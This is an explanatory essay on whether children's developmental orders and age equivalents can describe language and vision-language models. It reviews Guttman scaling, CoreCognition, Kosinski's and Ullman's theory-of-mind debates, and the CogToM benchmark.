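Testing professionals call a comparison with other people's scores a *norm-referenced* interpretation. A *criterion-referenced* interpretation relates a score to a defined area of skill, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education. A Maryland State Department of Education glossary gives "The test taker can read at the second grade level" as an example of a claim about what a test taker can do. A median cannot establish that claim, because it shows only how other people scored.

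The main American rules for testing are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME issues with two other professional bodies. The current edition dates from 2014, and a committee named in 2024 has been revising it. Standard 5.5, as quoted in the course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores*, requires test developers to explain clearly the rationale for any criterion-referenced interpretation they recommend. Moses writes that testing programmes should also report scores in ways that discourage misinterpretation. Reporting an age equivalent therefore does not by itself justify the conclusion that a child can do what children of that age can do.

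Some programmes do try to justify such conclusions. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress matches a multiple-choice question to the score at which pupils have a 74% chance of answering it correctly, and a written-answer question to the score at which they have a 65% chance. In a related method called *scale anchoring*, experts use the questions near a given score to describe what pupils with that score can do. Moses reports critics' objections that these descriptions rely on subjective judgement and that statistical analysis may not support them.

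In scale anchoring, the experts also assume that pupils can do everything described at the lower scores. Anyone who predicts other skills from an age equivalent assumes, more broadly, that people acquire skills in a fixed order. The adult learning Spanish did not follow that order, since she could drive before she knew any Spanish.

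## The assumption that skills are acquired in a fixed order

If someone tells you that a child reads like an eight-year-old, you probably assume the child can also do what seven-year-olds can do. This inference from an age equivalent would be valid if skills formed a *cumulative hierarchy*, in which having a later skill implies having all the earlier ones.

### Why skills might come in order

Some skills are prerequisites for others, which is one reason to expect an order. In the 1960s the American psychologist Robert Gagné drew up *learning hierarchies* for school subjects. He took a task, asked what a learner must already be able to do to learn it, and repeated the question for each answer until he reached skills that every pupil had. A hierarchy can be tested, because if it is correct, no pupil should have a skill without the ones beneath it.

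The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made the broader claim that thought develops in four stages. He believed that infants first learn through their senses and movements (the sensorimotor stage) and then begin to use symbols as children (preoperational). From about seven they reason systematically about concrete things (concrete operational), and from 11 or 12 about abstract ones (formal operational). Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, give the example of a young child who thinks that a row of coins contains more coins after someone has spread it out. Learning that the number stays the same, which Piaget called *conservation*, prepares the child for mathematics. Luo and colleagues note that researchers could not agree on the ages, and that even theorists close to Piaget have largely given up the idea of distinct stages. They keep the weaker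 idea that complex abilities build on simple ones.

People can also learn skills in a fixed order because schools teach them that way. American pupils usually take a year of geometry between two years of algebra, largely by custom. Language models don't follow such a timetable, since their training text mixes picture books with university textbooks.

General ability could also produce an order of acquisition. Children who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and most abilities improve with age. If some tasks demand more general ability than others, children will pass them later, even if no task depends on another. Larger models also tend to do better at most things, but a task that demands little of a child may demand a lot of a model.

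Only prerequisites could fix the order for a machine, because they depend on the skills themselves and not on how people grow up or go to school. Even prerequisites apply only if the machine does the later task the way people do. Long division on paper includes subtraction, so anyone using that method must be able to subtract. But a pocket calculator can multiply large numbers even though it can't count the apples in a bowl, which children learn to do years before they learn multiplication.

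Luo and colleagues think the order in which people acquire skills still matters for language models. They argue that small changes to a hard problem can make a model fail because its complex skills are not built on simple ones. They concede that this assumes models develop somewhat as people do, and that models may well be able to reach advanced reasoning in other ways. They also point out that people are exempt from Moravec's paradox partly by definition, since human ability is its standard of comparison.

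### The Guttman scale

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check whether a set of items forms a cumulative order. In a *Guttman scale*, the items are ordered so that a person's total score determines which ones they passed. On a five-item scale, someone with a total of three must have passed items 1, 2 and 3. Only six of the 32 possible patterns of passes and failures fit such a scale.

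Suppose that a child and a model both get three items right.

| Item, from earliest to latest | What a total of 3 predicts | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Responses that go against the scale | | 0 | 4 |

Guttman's *coefficient of reproducibility* is the share of responses that the totals predict correctly:

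coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses

The child's coefficient is 1, and the model's is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. Some researchers count errors more leniently, as the fewest responses that must change for a pattern to fit. Changing the model's two failures to passes would be enough, so its coefficient would be 0.6. Either way, the model's coefficient is far below 0.90, the usual minimum for a scale.

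The coefficient describes a whole group, though, so it can be high even when one member doesn't fit the scale. If 99 children fit the scale perfectly and the model is the hundredth test-taker, the coefficient is 1 − 4/500, or 0.992. A scale that works almost perfectly for children can therefore be useless for interpreting a model's total score.

### Wellman and Liu's scale

Psychologists have studied especially closely the order in which children come to understand other people's minds. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu gave 75 American preschoolers short tasks about what other people want, know, believe and feel. Five of the tasks formed a scale, meaning that children who passed a harder task had usually passed the easier ones too. The last column gives the order that a 2006 study found among 140 children in Beijing.

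| Task | What the child has to understand | American children who passed | Place in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Someone else may want something different | 95% | 1 |
| Diverse beliefs | Someone else may think something different when neither knows the truth | 84% | 3 |
| Knowledge access | Someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it | 73% | 2 |
| False belief | Someone may be wrong about what is in a familiar box | 59% | 4 |
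| Hidden emotion | Someone may feel one thing and show another | 32% | 5 |

The coefficient of reproducibility was 0.96, and 80% of the American children fitted the order exactly. But multiplying the pass rates shows that about 58% would fit even if the five skills were completely unrelated, because very easy and very hard tasks produce an order by themselves. Wellman and Liu also reported an index that corrects for this. It was 0.56, slightly above the customary minimum of 0.50, so the order is real but far from strict.

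Other researchers have mostly confirmed it. *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben* replicated the scale with 107 German children aged three to five, who did better and fitted the order more closely when they got the tasks from easiest to hardest. *The validity and scalability of the theory-of-mind scale* (2014) tested 68 children aged two to five. Their answers did not form a Guttman scale, but they did fit the looser Rasch scale, which uses the simple item-response formula that Tan and colleagues applied to their test. On a Rasch scale, a child is less likely to pass a harder item, but may still pass it and fail an easier one. If a child's ability is one unit above the first item and one unit below the second, this happens about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27).

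Children in Beijing typically learned first that someone who has not looked does not know, and later that people can hold different opinions. A later study found the same order in Iran. Psychologists usually explain this by upbringing, since some families stress shared knowledge and respect for elders, while others encourage children to have their own opinions. Whatever the cause, neither skill can be a prerequisite for the other if many children learn them in each order.

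Children also differ within a culture. In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter tested 184 children aged 3 to 12, some of whom were deaf or had autism or Asperger syndrome. Understanding sarcasm was a sixth step for every group, but children with autism took the earlier steps in a different order. The order therefore describes typical children in particular places well, but a model has neither their upbringing nor their brains.

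### CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models do better at the abilities that children acquire first. Its benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. The researchers designed 5 to 10 example situations for each ability, based on developmental psychology, and 12 annotators turned these into questions. In one question about object permanence, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers also collected answers from 20 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

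They tested 230 models with 11 wordings of the prompt, for 2,530 sets of results. They gave each model every multiple-choice question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its score was the share of correct answers. The table shows the human scores and those of two OpenAI models from 2024.

| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Where one object ends and another begins | 85.7% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
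| Sensorimotor | Continuity of objects | 78.9% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Sensorimotor | Spatial relations | 75.6% | 68.0% | 61.2% |
| Sensorimotor | Constant size, shape and colour | 90.7% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
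| Concrete operational | Conservation | 88.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| Concrete operational | Categories and subcategories | 71.9% | 57.5% | 75.5% |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

On average, models did best on the formal operational abilities, which Li and colleagues consider the last to develop, and much worse on most of the others. People did well on all of them. Models' scores on object permanence, continuity and spatial relations correlated only weakly with their scores on most of the later abilities, as did their scores on perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics. Li and colleagues concluded that models' later abilities are not built on the earlier ones.

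Larger models did little better than smaller ones on abilities from the two earlier stages. In seven of the nine, the gain from size was significantly smaller than in the latest stage, and in perspective-taking larger models did worse. Models that reason before answering did no better in most abilities and significantly worse in perspective-taking. The only prompt that clearly helped described the concept behind the question, and it raised accuracy by more than 6%.

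Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether correct answers came from understanding or from habit. Using a method they call *Concept Hacking*, they paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that looked almost the same but had the opposite answer. One picture shows a bridge of constant width that looks narrower as it stretches out to sea. In the altered picture, the bridge really does become narrower. Someone who understands perspective should answer both questions correctly.

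A model that gets only the original right is probably repeating a familiar answer, which the researchers call a *shortcut*, while one that gets only the altered version right may be treating distant things as if they really shrink. Most models beat chance on both versions but did worse than people, and almost none was equally accurate on the two. GPT-4o was among those that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered pictures. For a picture of a bridge that actually narrowed, its explanation was that converging lines created an illusion of narrowing.

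The pairs support the claim about shortcuts, at least for GPT-4o. The claim that larger models are more susceptible to them is weaker, because Li and colleagues themselves report no straightforward relation between size and susceptibility. There are also only 45 pairs, fewer than four per ability on average.

### Whether the stages and questions are right

CoreCognition took the order of the abilities from theory and did not test children on its questions, so its main result depends on whether it assigned each ability to the right stage. LEVANTE-bench, by contrast, gave children and models the same items, and tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for models too.

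Children probably develop two of CoreCognition's three latest abilities earlier than the benchmark assumes. Li and colleagues define understanding intentions as seeing "what others want" and date full understanding to about age 12. But on Wellman and Liu's scale, almost every preschooler understood that other people can want different things. Tool use means using an object to reach a goal, such as getting food. The CDC expects children to try to use a spoon by 18 months. The benchmark places perspective-taking in a stage that starts at about seven, but Luo and colleagues, who also worked on CoreCognition, cite evidence that children can do it at three.

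With the original stages, GPT-4o trails people by about 20 points on the nine earlier abilities and by less than one on the three later ones. Moving intentions and tool use into the early group changes these gaps to about 16 points for the early group and 10 for mechanical reasoning, the only late ability left. The difference between the two gaps shrinks from about 20 points to 6.

Even with the original stages, GPT-4o's scores do not rise steadily from the early stages to the late ones. It averages 71% on the sensorimotor abilities, 57% on the concrete operational ones and 87% on the formal operational ones. It also slightly outscored people at telling where one object ends and another begins, an ability that emerges in the first months of life. When the abilities are ranked by how well people scored instead of by age, 34 pairs are in the same order for GPT-4o and 32 are in the opposite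 order. Kendall's tau is about 0.03, so the two rankings are unrelated. Twenty people are too few to rank abilities reliably when most of their scores lie close together, but these results do not suggest that GPT-4o reverses the human order.

The questions also differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues made them harder than the tests psychologists give to children, reasoning that some models have expert knowledge. People missed 12% of the questions on object permanence. Every adult knows that a ball under a cup still exists, so these errors must have another cause, such as losing track of the cups. A model may make errors for the same reason, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an infant's understanding of object permanence.

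The question format also varies by ability. Questions about tool use need only a picture, while those about conservation use a video, and 85 of the models accept only one image at a time. These models received fewer than ten of the questions on object permanence. The number of answer options varies too, so the researchers divided each score by chance level, but a perfect score then becomes 2 on a true/false question and 4 on a question with four options. The raw scores show the same upward trend, so this adjustment does not create the result. The difference between pictures and videos may still contribute to it.

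The published scores are also puzzling. In seven of the thirty rows of the main results, the model does well at perspective-taking and very badly at understanding intentions, the reverse of GPT-4o. QVQ-72B-Preview, for example, scores 83.3% on the first and 30.7% on the second. Six of these seven are reasoning models, but according to the text, reasoning models are worse than others at perspective-taking and nearly perfect at understanding intentions. Someone may have switched the columns. The text also reports that o1 trails people by 15.9 points, though the listed averages differ by only 12.1.

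The weak correlations are less telling than they seem. Two skills can form a perfect hierarchy and still have a low correlation if one is much easier than the other. Take the first and last steps of Wellman and Liu's scale, and suppose that every child who passed the last one had also passed the first. With pass rates of p = 0.95 and q = 0.32, the correlation would be

φ = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))) = √(0.016 / 0.646) ≈ 0.16

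So a weak correlation does not rule out that one ability is a prerequisite for another. Li and colleagues also found that models' scores on most of the core abilities predicted how they did on 26 other benchmarks, so early abilities have some bearing on the rest.

A better test is to look for models that have a later skill without its supposed prerequisite. The researchers hold that understanding other people's intentions depends largely on understanding their perspectives. GPT-4o scored 85% on understanding intentions and 43% on understanding perspectives. Unless the questions measure something else, perspective-taking is not a prerequisite for a model's answers about intentions, though it may be for a child's.

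### What newer models do

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated CoreCognition with GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 84.4%, compared with 87.0% for people and 69.3% for GPT-4o in the original study. Models had by then reached human level on all the formal operational abilities, and also on object boundaries, the constancy of size, shape and colour, and conservation. The conservation result is in dispute, since the title of *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) contradicts it. On the benchmark as a whole, however, the gap that Li and colleagues had attributed to missing foundations had nearly closed within a year.

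Perspective-taking remained difficult on other tests. MMSI, one of the eight benchmarks that Cai and colleagues used, mostly asks where things are from different viewpoints. GPT-5 answered 41.8% of its questions correctly, compared with 97.2% for people and 25% for random guessing. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5 tried to match objects between views but misjudged how the camera had turned.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can work out how a card looks to a toy monkey on the opposite side, just as a 6 looks like a 9 from across a table. Of the models tested, 91.3% scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so their errors were systematic. About three quarters of all errors gave the camera's view instead of the monkey's.

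More reasoning seems to help newer models, unlike those in CoreCognition. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine leading models a task in which a director asks for objects on a set of shelves but cannot see all of them. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored the director's point of view on 78% of trials, much as children do, but reasoning corrected this in several models. In a second task, the models described the intentions behind the movements of animated triangles, and they attributed too little intention to the triangles. The model that responded like an adult on the director task was unlike typical adults on the triangle task, while the model that did best on the triangle task made childlike errors on the director task, so a single position on a developmental scale would misdescribe both models.

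Developers can also teach an early skill late. Infants begin to expect hidden objects to persist in their first months, but *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes teaching this to video-generating models that could already produce convincing films. The paper applies an earlier proposal by Luo and colleagues to give models core knowledge through large amounts of artificial training data. It presents 150 programs that produce animated scenes testing whether objects persist and stay solid, each of which made 10,000 examples with varying light, speed and camera angles. A model that received further training on these examples outperformed its direct competitors.

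## Claims that language models have a child's theory of mind

A well-known attempt to match a language model to a child's age tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know, believe and feel. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models a test that psychologists normally use with preschoolers, and reported that the best model did as well as much older children. When he made the test stricter, that model failed most of it, but a newer one matched six-year-olds. Researchers still disagree about what such a match means.

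### The false-belief task

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? An adult says the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A young three-year-old usually says the box, because that is where the marble is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of story in 1983, and experimenters often act it out with dolls.

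Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without thinking about what Sally believed. Experimenters usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

In another version, the experimenter shows a child a sweet box that turns out to contain crayons, then asks what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Younger children often say crayons, and older ones say sweets, according to *ToMChallenges* (2023).

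A 2001 analysis by Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks and found that children answer correctly half the time at about three years and eight months. The youngest children did worse than chance because they consistently gave the real state of affairs instead of guessing. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each further year, which implies about 75% correct a year after the halfway point and above 90% by age six.

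### Kosinski's forty tasks

Half of the 40 tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) resemble the story about Sally's marble, and the other half use a container with a misleading label. In one example, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside.

The model then had to continue two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what is inside, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found. The model's next word is its prediction, and Kosinski collected 1,000 continuations to see how stable that prediction was.

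A model could get this story right without working out what Sam believes, either by assuming that characters are always mistaken or by repeating the label. Kosinski added three control stories in which Sam's belief should be true. He also repeated all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, in case the model preferred one of the words. The table shows how the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 continued the phone call.

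| Story | What Sam should believe | Share of continuations with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in the bag, "chocolate" on the label | Chocolate | 100% |
| The same with popcorn and chocolate swapped | Popcorn | 100% |
| Control: Sam opens the bag and looks inside | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| Control: the label is correct | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Control: a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes him | Popcorn | 99.6% |

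Each task had eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right. A model guessing between two words would do this about once in 65,000 tasks. But a single wrong answer was enough to fail a task. ChatGPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks, and it could have failed the other ten with only ten wrong answers out of 640. Two older models solved 20% of the tasks, which could mean an error rate as low as 5%.

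The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), states that ChatGPT-4's 75% matches the performance of six-year-olds in past studies. No child took Kosinski's 40 tasks, however, and the model was scored more strictly. It had to give 16 correct answers to earn one point, which children in false-belief studies do not usually have to do. The comparison also depends on which past studies are used. On the curve from Wellman and colleagues, 75% is the score of a child not yet five.

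The age of the children that models were said to match changed a great deal as the test became stricter. In March 2023, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of the tasks, like a six-year-old. Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) cites Kosinski's early work as putting the best model, GPT-3.5, level with nine-year-olds. After reviewers asked for changes and Kosinski added the controls, no model older than November 2022 solved a single task, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Kosinski's change log notes that performance dropped but the conclusions stayed the same. *Making sense of transformer success* cites his research for different ages, three for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4.

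Kosinski suggests that theory of mind may have emerged as an unintended by-product of learning language. People constantly write about what others think and want, so a program that predicts text would do better if it could keep track of characters' beliefs. He concedes that sceptics may not want to credit a machine with theory of mind, but thinks a machine that behaves as if it had one would still matter.

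### Small changes to the stories

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, took two of Kosinski's original stories and changed them so that the characters would no longer be mistaken. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which had passed both originals, on the changed stories. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model had to say what the character believes.

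| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The basket becomes a glass chest, and the box is transparent | In the chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | On the basket | 97% |
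| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | In the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the basket | 99% |

In the story with the transparent bag, the model also had to complete a sentence about which snack Sam loves eating. It favoured popcorn, but adding an extra blank space before one sentence of the story made it favour chocolate.

Ullman argues against averaging a model's failures on simple variations of theory-of-mind tests with its successes. A program that gets a hundred easy products right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely at 213 × 261 scores over 99%, but it has not learned to multiply. Likewise, a failure on a simple variation can reveal more about a model's method than many successes on familiar items.

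Kosinski's controls answer part of this criticism. The cousin who tells Sam to ignore the label is nearly the same as Ullman's trusted friend, and ChatGPT-4 handled that version of the popcorn story almost perfectly. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%, which suggests that Ullman was right about that model. But none of the three controls for the popcorn story used a transparent bag, and ChatGPT-4 still failed a quarter of the tasks.

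Shapira and colleagues then tested models on a wider set of theory-of-mind problems, including altered ones. Their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unintended movements. It reports that models often relied on shallow shortcuts. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives a simple example of the error. Natalie puts a ring in one box, and Michal moves it to another while both are in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in the first box because she was unaware of the move, which would have been correct if she had left the room.

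One reply is that people also make mistakes on altered stories. Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. But *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that people also did worse on such stories in a later experiment, though models did significantly worse than people.

Hu and colleagues add that a harder story can test more than theory of mind. Answering correctly requires knowing what "transparent" implies and combining that with what Sam can see, so a model may fail because it gets the physics wrong. The wording can also mislead. Children watching dolls act out a scene choose what to attend to, but a reader expects every sentence to have a purpose. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, the reader may infer that she has to rely on the label.

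Some of Ullman's stories have this weakness. He kept the sentence that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even where John can see the cat through the box. The story for the question about Mark ends with the sentence that neither man knows what happened in his absence. This is literally true, since Mark moved the cat before he left, but it suggests that Mark doesn't know where the cat is either. These sentences may account for some of the errors, but they hardly explain the answer that Sam is fooled by a label she wrote herself.

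In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that had published Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers may have trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. They propose that a model has probably had such training if it attributes a false belief to someone looking at a transparent container. GPT-3.5 had already made this error in Ullman's tests. The error shows that a model is following the pattern of the familiar story, but it could have learned that pattern from either ordinary text or special training.

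These disputes concern models that developers have since replaced several times. The July 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* still illustrates the weakness with GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues' director task provides more direct evidence on current models. Unless they reasoned step by step, leading models of 2026 mostly failed to account for what another person could see. The task changes the setting completely, so it tests more than recall of a familiar story.

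If a 2026 model passed Ullman's eight stories, that would prove little, because the stories have been public since 2023 and could be in its training data. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of variations because developers could train on it, and he apologised in a footnote for the ones he had published.

### Other tests, and children who took the same ones

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, at recognising false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests. It did badly at recognising a *faux pas*, in which a speaker unintentionally hurts someone, for example by criticising curtains without knowing that the listener has just bought them.

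LLaMA2, by contrast, beat people on this test. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and that the original scores had wrongly ranked it above GPT. LLaMA2 may have tended to answer that people don't know things, which happens to be correct in a faux pas story. GPT scored low because it tended not to commit to that answer, even though it could infer that the speaker probably didn't know.

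*ToMBench* (2024) found similarly uneven results. GPT-4 outscored people on false-belief stories, but its best overall score across all the abilities was 75.3%, compared with 86.1% for people. The paper attributes GPT-4's strength on false belief partly to the fixed form of the stories, in which one person typically moves something without another knowing. A mental age based on those stories alone would have overstated GPT-4's ability on the rest of the test.

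None of these comparisons involved children, but van Duijn and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. The tests included non-literal language and higher-order false beliefs, such as what Anna thinks that Ben believes. Hu and colleagues report that models with extra training to follow instructions could outperform the children. This is better evidence than Kosinski's comparison because the children and the models took the same tests. But it compares total scores, which can hide differences between types of question, such as the differences in LEVANTE-bench's theory-of-mind results.

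Answering a question about a character's belief may also be easier than acting on that belief. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track people's beliefs but struggled to work out what to do as a result. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) put GPT-4o-mini in simulated everyday scenes where it had to choose a suitable action. The model's accuracy was consistently low, and no higher when only one person's belief mattered than when it had to consider what one person thought about another's. The paper concludes that the model did not track beliefs at all, but something else about the simulation may have been too hard for it. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model for its time.

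### The same answers or the same process

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. A person sees what someone does and infers a mental state. In their notation, the person applies a process f to an action A and arrives at a mental state M, while the model applies its own process f′ and arrives at M′:

M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

A language model can give the same answers as a person without reaching them in the same way. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot would pass the test without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

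Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, then either they have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children and still mislead us about machines. Children have had far less text to learn from than a language model, and we have reasons to think that their minds work differently.

By this account, the studies that credit models with a theory of mind mostly compare their answers with people's, while those that deny it mostly try to show that the process is different, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the process, but that question is harder to settle because psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. People may apply something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues.

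Hu and colleagues recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle. In one such benchmark, AGENT, a program can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to predict that a character will go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The test still measures behaviour, but a program that has only memorised scenes with bridges will probably fail.

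The distinction matters less for predicting how a model will answer familiar kinds of question than for predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where two processes that have given the same answers so far may give different ones. People make the second kind of prediction when they take an age label to describe what a model can do beyond the test.

### CogToM and the "developmental inversion"

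Tong, Yue and colleagues claim in *CogToM* (January 2026) that models acquire theory of mind in the wrong order. They adapted 46 types of task from psychology into 8,513 four-option multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The older Llama 2 models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the strongest models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, more than 80%. The task types used in earlier benchmarks were close to saturated, with many questions that nearly every model got right.

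Tong and colleagues also picked six tasks and arranged them by the age at which children learn them, from infancy to about six. The "yummy-yucky" task is among the earliest. In the version for models, Ayaka tastes three foods and likes only the broccoli, while "you" like cookies and dislike broccoli. Ayaka asks for more, and the model has to choose what to hand her. In the original experiment, published in 1997, 18-month-olds offered an adult the food the adult had liked, while 14-month-olds tended to offer what they liked themselves. A task about hidden emotions is among the latest, such as working out what a boy really feels when he laughs along with classmates who are laughing at his essay.

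Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on the six tasks, from the earliest to the latest. Of the 15 pairs of tasks, 14 show a higher score on the later task, and the exception is the step from 52% to 40%. Kendall's tau between children's age and the model's accuracy is therefore

τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15 ≈ 0.87

If the tasks had been hard for the model in the same order as for children, its accuracy would have fallen from left to right and tau would have been close to −1. Qwen-7B-Chat therefore nearly reverses the children's order.

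Qwen-7B-Chat's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six scores give a tau this high, so a random order would produce one about once in 120 tries. But Qwen-7B-Chat is one example from 22 models. If the scores of all 22 had been in random order, the probability that at least one would show such a trend would be about one in six. Tong and colleagues say that a considerable share of the models show the inversion, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but they also chose which six tasks to compare.

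The 5% score on one of the easiest tasks for children is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation seems to be that the model nearly always handed over its own favourite food, which is also the mistake that 14-month-olds make. A model that always did this would score zero. The average model scored about 60% on this task.

Tong and colleagues report that the strongest models' scores dip at one task instead of climbing steadily. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests the ability to work out who knows what from who was there to see it. Children learn these skills in the opposite order. On Wellman and Liu's scale, the question of whether someone who has not looked in a box knows what is inside comes two steps before hidden emotion.

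However, the See-Know question that Tong and colleagues print as an example is much harder than the one about the box. Kazuha is in a room with "you", Ayaka, Shogun and Yoimiya, who is asleep. He shows a picture of a maple tree and says there is treasure under it. Shogun leaves and Kokomi comes in. Kazuha then shows a picture of a cherry tree and says there is treasure under that one too. The model has to say who knows as much as "you" do, and the answer is Ayaka. A three-year-old who understands that looking leads to knowing could easily lose track of these people. GPT-5.1's score of 62% therefore doesn't show that it lacks this understanding, and no child took the CogToM questions.

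Tong and colleagues also told the models to give only the letter of the answer, with no explanation or reasoning. This restriction probably hurts most on questions that require keeping track of several people, and least on those where the story nearly gives the answer away, as when the boy in the hidden-emotion example "squeezed out a smile". Some models can reason privately before they answer, so the instruction may not have affected all of them equally. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5.1 would do better on See-Know if it could reason first.

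GPT-5.1's 96% may also be too high because the model helped create the test. It wrote most of the new scenes for 44 of the 46 tasks, including hidden emotions, and proposed the answers. Two human annotators then answered each question, and an expert reviewed the disagreements. At least one annotator agreed with GPT-5.1's answer on 97% of the hidden-emotion questions. However, GPT-5.1 still did poorly on See-Know, whose scenes it had also helped to write.

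The models scored lowest on two tasks about what another person sees. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each question was asked five times with the options in different positions, so a preference for one letter would also have produced about 25%. Many models must therefore have favored particular wrong answers or replied in a form that did not count.

One of these tasks uses a die with pictures instead of numbers. The sun, moon, star, cloud, umbrella and snowflake stand for one to six in that order, and opposite faces add up to seven. If "you" see the sun, which is one, the person opposite sees the snowflake, which is six. Solving this mostly takes reasoning about dice, and very little about another mind. When GPT-5.1 wrote such questions, both annotators agreed with its answer about 90% of the time. This suggests that the model could solve the puzzle,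 though it does not show how the model scored when it had to answer with a single letter.

In the other task, the model reads a description of four objects on a table and has to work out how they look from another side. GPT-5.1 could not write usable new examples, so a script generated them by replacing the objects in five existing sets of questions. The 300 questions are therefore variations on a handful of puzzles. A model that makes a mistake on one will tend to repeat it on dozens, so the score for perception is far less reliable than a score from 300 separate questions would be.

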